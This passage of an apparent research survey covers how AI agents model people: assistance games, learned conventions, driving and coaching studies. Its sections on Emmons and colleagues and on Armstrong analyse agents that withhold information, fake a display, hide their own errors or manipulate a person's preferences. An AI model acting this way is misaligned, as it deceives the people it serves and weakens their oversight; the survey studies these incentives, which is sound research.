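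Suppose θ = 0.49, so that staples are worth slightly more. A human who ignores the agent makes two staples, worth 1.02. The agent concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the agent infers that the human is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own production but gains 4.1 from the agent's.

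Making one of each is the better lesson when 1 + 50 is greater than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ). This holds when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. An expert who ignored the agent would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human steering a robot across a grid in which some areas were worth more than others. They compared two demonstrators. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the other areas. The second was designed to teach and visited several valuable areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot performed better after the teaching demonstrations. Both demonstrators were programs, so the result shows the benefit of teaching this way but not whether people do it.

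### One round of reasoning about each other

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify games in which both players can work out the same convention without agreeing on it beforehand. Their method builds up four models:

1. A lone expert pursues the goal and ignores the agent.
2. A literal agent assumes that it is watching a lone expert.
3. A pedagogic human predicts how a literal agent will respond and acts accordingly.
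4. A pragmatic agent assumes that it is watching a pedagogic human.

An example with toy blocks illustrates this. Two blocks are already stacked. The human adds a block, and then the agent adds one. One possible goal, here called the wide shape, needs both new blocks at the side. The other, the tall shape, needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

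Suppose the agent initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2, and the human puts a block at the side. A lone expert would always do this for the wide shape and half the time for the tall one. The literal agent therefore computes

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × ½) = 1/3

and puts its own block on top, which completes the tall shape. If the human had put a block on top, the agent would have put its block at the side, with the same result. A human who wants the wide shape can do nothing to get it. Lazarski and Fisac describe the agent as incorrigible in this situation, which arises whenever the initial probability of the wide shape is below 1/3.

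A pedagogic human who wants the tall shape puts a block on top, because the literal agent then knows which shape to build. A human who wants the wide shape puts a block at the side, which gives the literal agent a small chance of guessing right. A pragmatic agent can therefore take "top" to mean tall and "side" to mean wide, and it always completes the right shape.

But many people may simply do the task without thinking about the agent. With the wide shape wanted 20% of the time, and an agent that always takes the action it thinks best, the average rewards are:

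| | Human acts as a lone expert | Human acts pedagogically |
|---|---|---|
| Literal agent | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Pragmatic agent | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic agent is better on average only if more than half of its users behave pedagogically. Lazarski and Fisac argue that it has an advantage even when its model of the user is wrong, because it responds more to what the human does. In this example, someone who wants the wide shape always gets it from the pragmatic agent and never from the literal one. People who want the tall shape and happen to start at the side are worse off with the pragmatic agent.

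Lazarski and Fisac prove that their method finds an optimal pair of policies if the pedagogic human's best actions differ for every goal and signalling the goal loses no reward. Under these conditions, the method takes little more computation than planning with a known goal. It also assumes that the human acts on very small advantages. If the literal agent rarely makes mistakes (β = 5 in the Boltzmann formula used earlier), a human who wants the wide shape gains only about 0.07 by choosing the side over the top.

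The tea-or-coffee game meets neither condition. Pointing costs 1, and an expert acting alone would wait whichever drink they wanted, so a literal agent learns nothing when the human points. A human who predicts this will keep waiting, so no convention emerges. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) makes the related objection that pragmatic-pedagogic methods in general are not guaranteed to choose actions that distinguish every possible goal.

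### Learning a convention over many rounds

Players who meet repeatedly could learn a convention instead of deducing it. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, described earlier, the agent sees the shared reward after each round but not θₜ, the human's preference in that round. They measure success by *assistance regret*:

α · max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θₜ) − Σ rₜ

The maximum is over all pairs of fixed policies, rₜ is the reward the players received in round t, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Assistance regret measures how much the two players could have gained together, whereas ordinary regret measures how much one player could have gained by acting differently. Assistance regret therefore also counts the loss from never finding a convention.

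Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms that provably make average assistance regret shrink to zero for α = 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. In the long run, the players earn at least 63% of what the best pair of policies would have earned. In the tea-or-coffee game, this guarantees only 2.2 per round, less than the 2.5 from always waiting, though the algorithms may do better.

The figure of 63% comes from a limit on computation. Suppose a person can make only k different gestures, and each dish the agent can cook suits some of the person's moods. The agent can then respond with at most k different dishes, and the best convention uses the k dishes that together suit the most moods. This is the *maximum coverage* problem, and guaranteeing more than 63% of the best result is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this to learning, showing that no efficient algorithm can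 achieve a similar guarantee for any larger α if RP ≠ NP, a standard assumption in complexity theory. Their algorithm reaches 63% by relying on the fact that each added dish helps less than the one before.

The speed of learning depends on how much the players agree beforehand:

| | Growth of assistance regret | Average per round after a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
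| No prior agreement | T^(3/4) | 0.03 |
| Shared codebook | T^(1/2) | 0.001 |

If the two players have no prior agreement, the human works out a plan for both, follows their own half, and rarely changes it. The agent learns by trial and error which response to each human action yields the most reward, and adapts quickly when the human's plan changes. If they share a codebook, the human can announce a new plan through a sequence of actions, so the agent doesn't have to rediscover it. The T^(1/2) rate is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. In both versions, the human does the harder calculation, using an optimization algorithm that no real person would follow.

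The guarantees also assume that preferences do not depend on how the players have acted. If an adversary can choose the preferences in response to play, regret can grow in proportion to T. Suppose there are three possible preferences, but the human has only two signals. In every round, there is at least one preference that the agent has at most a ½ chance of identifying, and the adversary can always choose it. In hindsight, a fixed convention for signaling the two most frequent preferences would have been right at least two thirds of the time. The players' average regret is therefore at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 per round, however long they play.

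This bound compares the players with the full reward of the best pair, rather than 63% of it. It also assumes an adversary who knows the players' strategies and always picks the worst preference for them. A person whose tastes shift in response to the agent is probably less hostile than this adversary, but the guarantees don't cover that person either.

### When a helpful agent would hide information

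In the games described so far, both players see the whole state. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of it and ask whether an agent that shares the human's goal would ever withhold information from the human.

In one example, the agent installs CUDA, as in the software example from the previous section, but logging is initially switched off. The installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA works and −2 if not, or do nothing for 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing. If the agent switches logging on first, the human can see whether the installation worked and runs the experiment only when it did, for an average of 0.5. The optimal agent therefore reveals its errors, whereas an agent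 trained on the evaluator's approval could learn to hide them.

Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes with observations* if another action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the human more information. They find three situations in which an optimal or best-responding agent interferes.

A human asks for a list of available CUDA versions and will install one of them. Only the agent has information about which versions are compatible with the other software, and it cannot share this information directly. Its best policy is to delete the incompatible versions from the list, so that any version the human picks will work. All optimal pairs of policies in this game involve such deletions.

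This seems to contradict a basic result of decision theory, that free information never hurts a single decision-maker. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by considering the agent's whole policy. A human who knows how the agent filters the list can tell from the filtered list which versions are compatible, and the full list would not show this. They prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies in which the agent's policy, judged as a whole, does not interfere. Interference is also unnecessary if the agent can communicate freely with the human, but real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

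A human chooses between two computers, both designed for ordinary processing. The agent will later have to choose a computer for the human, so it is trying to learn whether the human prefers machines with graphics chips. It can make one of the two look like a graphics machine and observe which one the human picks. If the human simply picks whichever looks better, this false display is the agent's best response.

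The incentive disappears if the human and the agent can communicate freely, or if they have agreed that picking the first machine means "I prefer graphics chips". Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate beliefs, but a human who takes the display at face value will be wrong about which machine they have chosen.

**The human makes mistakes.** A human has to choose between two settings of a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. If the human follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the results are:

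| | What the human compares | Chance of choosing correctly | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 with 0, or 7 with 0 | 73% or 99.9% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 4 with 0 | 98% | 3.93 |

The agent shows the summary. The difference is small and depends on the formula's assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. A human who always chose the better setting would do equally well with either document.

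In simulations of a shopping game, Emmons and colleagues found that the more private information the agent had about products, the stronger its incentive to hide them from the human. When the agent hides a product, the human can infer that the agent rates it poorly, but can't use their own knowledge of it.

### What if people do not know what they want?

The original game assumes that the human knows θ and acts rationally to achieve it. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong argues that neither assumption is true, and that an agent built on them could manipulate people while appearing only to learn from them.

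Suppose the agent can use propaganda or drugs to make a tea drinker crave coffee before it makes them a drink. The human then acts to get tea if left alone and coffee if manipulated. The agent could treat this behaviour as partly irrational and try to infer the real preference. But behaviour alone does not determine which part reflects the preference and which part is irrational, so the designers would have to add assumptions.

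Alternatively, the agent could conclude that the human has always had a compound preference, for tea if left alone and for coffee if manipulated. Formally, the agent then only learns θ and never changes it, but in practice it chooses what the human will want. Suppose it makes coffee perfectly but spoils half of its tea. Manipulating the human and making coffee is then worth 3, while leaving the human alone and making tea is worth only 1.5, so the agent manipulates.

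The human's behaviour does not determine these values. If the coffee part of the compound preference were worth a tenth as much, the human would act the same in either condition, but the agent would compare 0.3 with 1.5 and leave the human alone. The agent's decision therefore depends on assumptions it made before it observed the human.

One commenter on Armstrong's post said that the game lacks a variable for the human's internal state, which the agent can affect but cannot see. Adding one gives something like the dynamic reward MDP of Carroll and colleagues, which still leaves open which preference counts. Another commenter thought the failings were minor, because an agent can hardly be expected to find out what people want if people can't work it out themselves. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about ignorance but a weaker answer to the objection about manipulation, because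 an agent could leave people's preferences alone without knowing what they are.

Another problem is that θ may leave out something the person cares about. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, considers a robot that may depart from a person's orders to serve them better. If its model has this kind of omission, the robot can keep making mistakes however long it observes the person.

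### Helping someone who is still learning

Chan (2017), in *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the assumption that the human knows θ. Neither player knows θ at the start, but the human learns from experiencing the rewards, while the agent sees only the human's actions.

Chan's own tea-or-coffee game has different numbers. The human has a fixed favourite but has tried neither drink. Each day the favourite earns 1 and the other drink 0, and making a drink costs the human 0.1. The agent can make the drink or leave it to the human. Over 15 days, the expected totals are:

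| Agent's policy | Total |
|---|---|
| Let the human make a drink on day 1, then copy it every day | 7.4 |
| Never help | 13.0 |
| Make a drink on day 1, let the human choose on day 2, then copy that choice | 14.4 |

The first policy would be best if the human knew the favourite from the start. Because the human doesn't, the policy copies a random first choice forever and does worse than no help. Under the third policy, the agent first gives the human something to learn from, then watches what the human does with it.

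This weaker assumption makes planning harder because the agent needs beliefs about the human's beliefs. Chan shows that the problem reduces to a POMDP if the human has limited memory, but the number of states is multiplied by the number of possible memory contents.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a simpler version. In each round, the human asks for one of several slot machines, the agent decides which one to play, and the human sees the payout. If the human already knows which machine is best but sometimes errs, the agent can just play the one requested most often. If the human is still learning, this rule can lock both players into a bad machine, because the human never sees the others pay out. The agent can avoid this by trying every machine from time to time, but less and less often. The average loss then shrinks to zero if the human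 most often requests the machine with the best record so far.

People who learn badly alone can be the easiest to help. Someone who repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss will never stop returning to bad machines. But the agent can infer from each request exactly whether the last round paid out, so Chan and colleagues prove that a suitable agent can do as well as if it saw the payouts. In Chan's earlier simulations, with four machines and 15 rounds, such a player won an average of 8.48 times alone, the fewest of five simulated players. With an agent trained to help them, the same player won 9.94 times, a higher average than two of the players who had done better alone.

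This only works if the agent interprets the requests correctly. In the same simulations, a player who usually chose the machine with the best record won 9.19 times alone, but only 8.99 times with an agent trained to help a different kind of learner. Hadfield-Menell notes that when people use their actions purely as signals, the results can be arbitrarily bad if the agent interprets those signals differently than people intend.

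## How can people with limited foresight, changing habits or aims of their own be modelled?

In an assistance game, the human and the agent share a goal, and the human acts sensibly to reach it. Many people don't fit this description. The driver on the narrow road would like to go first, a patient may skip exercises that would help, and a worker may not know what a new robot can do. Researchers model such people by specifying what they know, what they want and how they respond to the agent. In most cases the agent's problem then becomes an MDP or a POMDP again, and the quality of its plan depends on how accurate the assumed responses are.

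### Players with rewards of their own

A *Markov game*, also called a stochastic game, gives each player their own rewards. Suppose the driver's rewards mirror the car's, and neither gets anything if both wait. Each cell gives the car's reward first:

| | Driver goes | Driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | −20, −20 | 10, 5.9 |
| Car waits | 5.9, 10 | 0, 0 |

Besides the two Nash equilibria described earlier, in which one party goes and the other waits, this game has a third in which each goes with probability 0.28. This makes the other indifferent between going and waiting, and each earns only 1.6 on average. In a game with many states, each cell of the payoff table also includes the discounted value of the next state, so the players need an equilibrium for the whole game.

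An equilibrium requires each party to know the other's policy and respond to it perfectly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object that an equilibrium doesn't specify what a player should do if the other party departs from it. A car can compute all three equilibria and still be unable to predict whether this driver will wait.

### Planning for the driver's reaction

One way to choose between the equilibria is to let the car move first. In a *leader-follower game*, the follower sees what the leader does and plays a best response, and the leader plans for that response. If the car enters the narrow stretch first, the driver gets 5.9 for waiting and −20 for going, so the driver waits and the car earns 10.

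Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, applied this idea to motorways and junctions. Let x be the current state of both vehicles, and let u_A and u_H be the sequences of steering and acceleration that the agent and the human choose. The driver's predicted response is

u_H*(x, u_A) = argmax R_H(x, u_A, u_H)

where the maximum is over u_H. The car then chooses the u_A that maximizes its own reward, R_A(x, u_A, u_H*(x, u_A)). Sadigh and colleagues estimate the driver's reward R_H from recorded driving by inverse reinforcement learning, assuming that drivers choose better actions more often but not always.

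A car that treats drivers as moving obstacles stays out of their way and merges behind them. The car that planned for their reactions used manoeuvres that nobody had programmed as signals: it merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, blocked two lanes to move a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get the other driver to go first.

The car can also act to find out what kind of driver it faces. Sadigh and colleagues give it an extra reward for reducing its uncertainty:

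reward = H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ · r_goal

Here b_t is the car's belief about the driver at time t, H measures how uncertain that belief is, r_goal is the reward for making progress, and λ is the weight on that reward. The car can therefore gain by edging towards another lane just to see whether the driver brakes.

This kind of planning takes a lot of computation, because the car has to predict the driver's best response to every plan it considers. In the formula, the driver also responds to the car's whole plan, as if they knew it in advance. The plan can depend heavily on how reliably drivers choose what is best for them. If the driver on the narrow road follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.1, they give way to the entering car 93% of the time. Going is then worth 7.9 to the car and waiting 4.3. With β = 0.03, they give way only 69% of the time, so going is worth 0.6 and waiting 3.4.

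A leader that pursues only its own reward may also be unpleasant for other drivers. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) therefore builds courtesy towards them into the car's planning, and allows for drivers who don't act rationally. It also reports that courtesy helps explain how people drive.

### Beliefs about each other's beliefs

In a leader-follower game, the driver doesn't need to guess what the car will do. When both parties have to guess, each may form beliefs about what the other believes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's *interactive POMDP* represents this by adding a model of the other party to the hidden state. This model can include the other party's beliefs, rewards and ways of observing the world. Each party acts to maximise its own expected return given its beliefs, which may differ from the other's.

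To keep the beliefs from nesting forever, the modeller assigns each party a level. On the narrow road, the first three levels look like this:

- **Level 0.** The driver treats the car as noise that goes with a fixed probability f. Going is worth 10 − 30f to the driver and waiting 5.9f, so the driver goes if f is below 0.28. A bold driver, who expects cars to go 10% of the time, will go. A wary driver, who expects 50%, will wait.
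- **Level 1.** The car knows that the driver is a level-0 driver but not which kind. If both kinds are equally likely, going is worth −5 to the car and waiting 2.95, so it waits. Now suppose that bold drivers slow down on approach 20% of the time and wary ones 80%. If this driver slows down, the probability that they are bold falls to 0.2, and the car goes.
- **Level 2.** The driver knows that the car reasons in this way. Slowing down would make the car go, leaving the driver with 5.9. Keeping up speed makes the car wait, so the driver can go and earn 10. The driver keeps up speed, even if they would have been wary at level 0.

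A level-3 car that expected this bluff would learn nothing from the driver's speed.

After each observation, the agent has to update its beliefs about the road and the other party's model, and work out how the other party has updated their own beliefs. If the agent considers M models at each level, planning at level l takes about as much work as solving M^l POMDPs. With ten models, that means 10 POMDPs at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3, and each can be hard to solve by itself.

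Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that neither party can directly observe or change the other's model. The car can influence the driver's beliefs only through events the driver observes. This assumption fails if the driver has read the car's published decision rules.

### People who learn what the agent can do

A person may share the agent's goal but be wrong about what the agent can do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) reverses the assistance game, so that the agent knows the shared reward and the human has to learn it. In the experiment, a person and a robot arm clear a table three times, and the reward each time is the number of objects that end up in the bins. The person doesn't know that the robot may knock a bin off the table when it reaches for the nearest bottle, or that it can't lift the farthest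 bottle while that bottle is full of water.

| Robot's action | Human only clears cups | Human also moves a bin | Human also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The human best responds to the robot's action according to the payoffs they believe in, which at first means only clearing cups. After each round, with probability α, they learn the row of payoffs for the action the robot took, and otherwise they learn nothing. They don't forget rows they have learned.

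The robot usually can't see whether the person has learned. Its state therefore has one entry for each of its actions. The entry is 0 if the robot has never tried the action, ψ if it has tried it but doesn't know whether the person learned from it, and 1 once the person has given the best response. Suppose α = 0.9 and the robot tries to pick up both bottles in every round:

1. In round 1 it fails, for a reward of 0. The entry changes from 0 to ψ.
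2. In round 2 the person empties the bottle and moves the bin with probability 0.9. The expected reward is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6.
3. By round 3 the entry is 1 with probability 0.9 and still ψ with probability 0.1. The expected reward is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 3.96.

The total is 7.56. Picking up only the nearest bottle in every round would earn 6.78, and doing nothing would earn 6. The robot should therefore fail on purpose in the first round to show the person what it can't do.

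A robot that overestimates how much people learn makes a different plan. If it assumes that one mishap teaches the person every row, it picks up the nearest bottle first and then both, expecting to earn 8.56. But a person who has only seen a bin fall has no reason to empty a bottle. Under the partial-learning model, this plan earns 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6.

Nikolaidis and colleagues compared the two assumptions with 60 participants. When the robot couldn't observe learning, it earned 42% more if it assumed partial learning than if it assumed complete learning. When the experimenter asked participants what they had learned and told the robot, the difference was 52%. The calculation above predicts 64% where the experiment found 42%. The actual difference was smaller partly because some people emptied the bottle without having seen the robot fail, and only 73% gave the best response after one failure,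 rather than the assumed 90%.

With m actions, the robot's state can take 3^m values, or 59,049 for ten actions. If the robot can observe when the person learns, the computation grows only in proportion to m times the number of rounds. In that case, once the person has learned a row, the robot should never switch to one they haven't learned. If a better row were worth teaching now, it would have been worth teaching earlier, when more rounds remained to benefit from it.

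### People whose way of responding changes

The person at the table always learns by the same rule. Other people have habits the agent has not seen before, and some change those habits.

The easier case is a user whose habits are fixed but unknown. Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents*, describe each user by a hidden type, which also determines what the agent should do for them. They prove that an agent with one fixed policy for everyone can do arbitrarily badly. Their agent learns a best response to each of many types during development. After deployment, it estimates the user's type from the user's actions and uses the policy it learned for the closest type.

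If the estimate is wrong by ε, the loss is at most

εα · r_max / (1 − γ) + I · √(2βε) · r_max / (1 − γ)²

Here r_max is the largest reward. The constants α and β, unrelated to the learning probability and the Boltzmann parameter above, limit how quickly rewards and behaviour change with the type. I, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how much the user's actions affect the next state. With γ = 0.9, an influence of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, an error of 0.01 could reduce the return by 1.5 out of a possible 10. Nearly all of this loss comes from the second term, so mistakes about users matter most where users have influence.

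Parekh and Losey, in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, study people who change. A robot and a human each add a block to their own tower, and the robot earns a reward if the blocks match. During interaction i, the human follows a strategy zᵢ that the robot can't see, such as "add an orange block". The strategy then changes according to

zᵢ₊₁ = f(zᵢ, τᵢ)

where τᵢ is the robot's record of what it saw, did and earned. The rule f is also hidden. It differs between people, and the same person may switch to another rule at any time.

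Suppose there are two colours, green and orange. A collaborative person copies the robot's last choice, while a competitive one picks the other colour. After the first round, a robot that always adds green will always match the collaborative person and never match the competitive one. If it alternates colours, the results are reversed. Earlier methods learned one rule and assumed that everyone followed it, so they could succeed with one of these people and fail completely with the other.

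Parekh and Losey's algorithm, RILI, learns to predict both the strategy and the rule from recent interactions. It then chooses actions that lead the person towards strategies that give the robot more reward. For example, the robot may try to get the person to use blocks that it can reach more easily. RILI needs no prior description of what the person knows or wants, but it needs experience with many kinds of partners. In the tower experiment, the robot trained with simulated partners before interacting 30 times with each participant. Parekh and Losey also derive a lower bound on the robot's average reward with new people, which holds only if these people come from the same population as those it was tested on.

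### Advice that people may ignore

An agent that only gives advice has to allow for people who don't take it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, assume that a person follows advice with a fixed probability, called their *adherence*, which may depend on the situation and the advice. Otherwise, the person takes one of the other actions they would usually take. The agent can also *defer*, giving no advice and leaving the person to their usual policy.

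The best advice can then differ from the best action. Suppose a navigation app can recommend either a safe road worth 6 or a short cut worth 10 if the driver also follows the next instruction, but −10 if they miss the turn. If the driver follows each instruction with probability q, the short cut has an expected value of 20q − 10 once they are on it. The app should recommend it only if q is above 0.8, even though it is the better route for a driver who always follows instructions.

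Frequent advice can also be annoying, so Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's reward each time it advises. They prove that the agent then advises only if advising now, and as well as possible afterwards, would raise the reward by at least the penalty compared with giving no further advice. A higher penalty restricts the advice to more critical moments.

Because the person's usual policy and adherence are both fixed, the human is oblivious and the agent faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are pieces of advice. The structure still makes learning faster, because better adherence can never lower the best achievable reward. The agent can therefore start by assuming that people will follow all its advice, and correct this assumption as they ignore some of it. With H steps per episode, S states and A actions, an agent that knows the environment and the person's usual policy needs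 on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best result. If it knows nothing, Chen and colleagues' method needs H⁵SA/ε². With ten steps, ten states, two actions and ε = 1, that is 20,000 episodes against 2 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

People's actual adherence to advice probably depends on how good earlier advice was. Other researchers treat trust as a hidden state that changes over time, which turns the MDP into a POMDP.

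### A human who can overrule the agent

Sometimes the agent acts unless a person stops it. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) models this as a sequential game. At each step the agent proposes an action, and the human sees it and either allows it or replaces it with another. The human incurs a penalty c for overruling the agent, which represents the effort of taking over.

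The human has their own view of the task, which may be wrong. Çelikok and colleagues assume that the human is optimistic and expects to agree with the agent from the next step on. Such a person overrules a proposed action a exactly when

V_H − Q_H(a) > c

where V_H is the value of the action the human thinks best and Q_H(a) is the value they assign to the proposal. The agent knows neither the human's view of the task nor c. It keeps a set of possible human models, discards those that don't fit the person's decisions, and plans with the rest.

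One example of limited foresight is a person who asks their car to drive them to a vegan restaurant when the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The person multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), a rule called *hyperbolic discounting*. Suppose k = 1, the vegan meal is worth 10, and the doughnut is worth 5 but comes three steps sooner. When the doughnut is five steps away, it is worth 5/6 ≈ 0.8 and the meal 10/9 ≈ 1.1, so the person prefers the meal. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 5 and the meal 10/4 = 2.5, so the person takes the wheel to stop for it. With the usual discount factor γ, the preference would never reverse, because the ratio between the two values would stay the same.

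In the simulations, the car's best option depended on c:

| Cost of overruling | What happens with a short-sighted person |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | The person overrules the car and stops for a doughnut |
| 0.21 to 0.4 | The person accepts a detour that avoids the shop and takes two extra steps |
| Above 0.4 | The person lets the car take the shortest route |

In the middle case, the car first tried the shortest route. After the person overruled it, the car updated its beliefs and took the detour from then on. In another simulation, the human was right and the agent had the wrong model of the task. The agent learned a better policy by avoiding actions the human would overrule. All the humans were simulated, so these results don't show whether real people decide this way.

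A harder problem arises when the agent and the human disagree about what they have observed. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that collects valuable rocks. The agent knows that the rover's sensor works well at a distance, but the human thinks it is unreliable. After one distant measurement, the agent is confident that a rock is good, but the human is not and won't let the rover collect it. The agent could repeat the measurement until the human is convinced, but this may take longer than driving to every rock.

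### Helping people who undervalue the future

An agent can also try to change how a person weighs the future, instead of working around their short-sightedness as the car with the detour does. In *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) study tasks that require long effort before they bring benefits, such as physical therapy. They model the patient as a perfect planner with an unhelpful MDP, in which the discount factor is very low or the exercises are very unpleasant. The patient knows this MDP, at least subconsciously, but the agent has to infer it, often from only tens or hundreds of interactions.

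Suppose each session costs the patient 1, recovery is worth 10, every session brings progress, and quitting is worth 0. With n sessions left, carrying on is worth

10γⁿ − (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

With five sessions left, this is 1.8 for a patient with γ = 0.9 but −1.6 for one with γ = 0.5, who quits. With two sessions left, it is 1.0 even for γ = 0.5, so the patient needs help only early on. An app could ask the patient to imagine the recovery as if it were happening now, which might raise γ for a while, but γ would have to rise to just over 0.8 to get the patient through the first session. The app could instead offer badges or encouragement to reduce the burden of each session, which would have to fall from 1 to about 0.16.

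Each intervention lasts for one decision and carries a penalty, so the agent must choose when to help. Nofshin and colleagues give two examples with γ = 0.1. If the patient finds exercise very unpleasant, the agent intervenes only when the patient is one step from the goal, presumably because help would not be enough earlier. If the patient minds exercise less, the agent helps at every stage except the last, which the patient completes alone.

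Nofshin and colleagues show that planning with this simple model can also produce good interventions for many simulated people who behave in more complicated ways. But the agent earns its reward when the patient reaches the goal they stated, even if they would now rather quit. So the designers have decided which of the patient's preferences counts, as designers must also do in the dynamic reward MDPs of Carroll and colleagues.

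### An agent that coaches

An agent that helps people succeed now can leave them less able to succeed alone. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore give the learner and the coach different rewards. The learner wants to do well with whatever help is available. The coach's reward is the return that the learner could expect if all help stopped now:

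coach's reward = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | no more help]

Wang and colleagues argue that an assistance game can't represent this because it requires a single shared reward. A learner whose real aim is to improve would arguably share the coach's reward, but might still rely on the coach in the moment.

Wang and colleagues trained a coach for drone racing. The drone's command mixes the learner's command with an expert program's, and the coach sets the proportions. If the expert would turn left at 10 degrees per second, the learner turns right at 20, and the expert's share is 70%, the drone turns left at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 degree per second. If the expert's share were smaller, the learner would miss the gate and might learn from the mistake.

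The coach can't see the learner's skill, so it infers it from how fast they pass each gate. In training, simulated learners follow the Boltzmann formula, with a β that rises with skill. Each success or failure has some probability of changing their skill. Novices gain most from success, and skilled learners gain more from failure than novices do. With these rules in the simulator, the learner is part of the environment again, and the coach faces a POMDP. A simulated learner's actions depend only on what they see and how skilled they are, so the model doesn't represent someone who stops trying because the coach will correct their mistakes.

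Thirty-three people then trained in a drone simulator for about 40 minutes, in three groups of 11:

| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Reduction in failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to build skill | 27.9% | 3.5 |
| Reduces help on a fixed schedule | 11.3% | 2.0 |
| Corrects only as much as necessary | 6.2% | 1.1 |

The group with the trained coach improved significantly on both measures. Wang and colleagues also describe the gains over the other two coaches as significant, but the direct comparisons between groups gave p-values between 0.09 and 0.16. The study is good evidence that people improved with this coach, but weaker evidence that it was better than the other two.

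### The models compared

| Model | What the human knows | What the human wants | How the human responds | What the agent computes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious human | Not modelled | Not modelled | By a fixed rule | A best response | Ignores responses to the agent's policy |
| Assistance game | The shared reward | The same as the agent | Partly to teach the agent | The best pair of policies | Both must settle on the same convention |
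| Markov game | All rewards and the agent's policy | Their own reward | By playing an equilibrium | An equilibrium | There may be several |
| Leader-follower game | The agent's plan | Their own reward | With a best response to the plan | The best plan, given that response | A prediction for every plan considered |
| Interactive POMDP | Has beliefs about the world and the agent | Their own reward | With a best response to those beliefs | A best response to nested beliefs | About M^l POMDPs |
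| Partial adaptation | The payoffs learned so far | The same as the agent | With a best response to believed payoffs | When to reveal what it can't do | Up to 3^m states |
| Latent strategy | Not specified | Not specified | By a hidden, changing rule | Actions that steer the strategy | Training with many partners |
| Adherence | Not modelled | Not modelled | Follows advice with a fixed probability | What to advise, and when | Many episodes |
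| Override | The proposed action and their own view of the task | The best result in their own view | Overrules if the gain exceeds the cost | Proposals the human will accept | Planning over many human models |
| Short-sighted planner | Their own MDP | Their own reward, heavily discounted | With the best plan for that MDP | When to intervene, and how | Inferring the MDP from little data |
| Coaching | The task, as far as their skill allows | To do well now | According to their skill | How much to help | A simulator of how people learn |

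## Do explicit human models help with real people, and what if they are wrong?

Agents trained with a model of human behaviour have mostly done better with real people than agents trained only with copies of themselves. The benefit depends on how closely the model resembles the people the agent meets, and some agents trained without human data have done just as well. In most of these trials, the researchers put a fitted human model into the environment, so the agent still learned a best response to an oblivious human.

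### A cooking game for two

An early and influential trial used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compared three ways to train an agent for this game:

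- In *self-play*, the agent practises with a copy of itself.
- In *population-based training*, it practises with other agents that are learning at the same time.
- In training with a human model, it practises with a program that imitates recorded human play. The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and used half of them for this model.

Self-play had already produced agents that beat experts at competitive games like Go, but Carroll and colleagues explain why this success may not carry over to cooperation. An agent that expects a perfect opponent can only gain from the opponent's mistakes. In their example, it plans for a reward of 3 and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. If the agent instead expects a perfect partner, it may choose a plan worth 8 and get only 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

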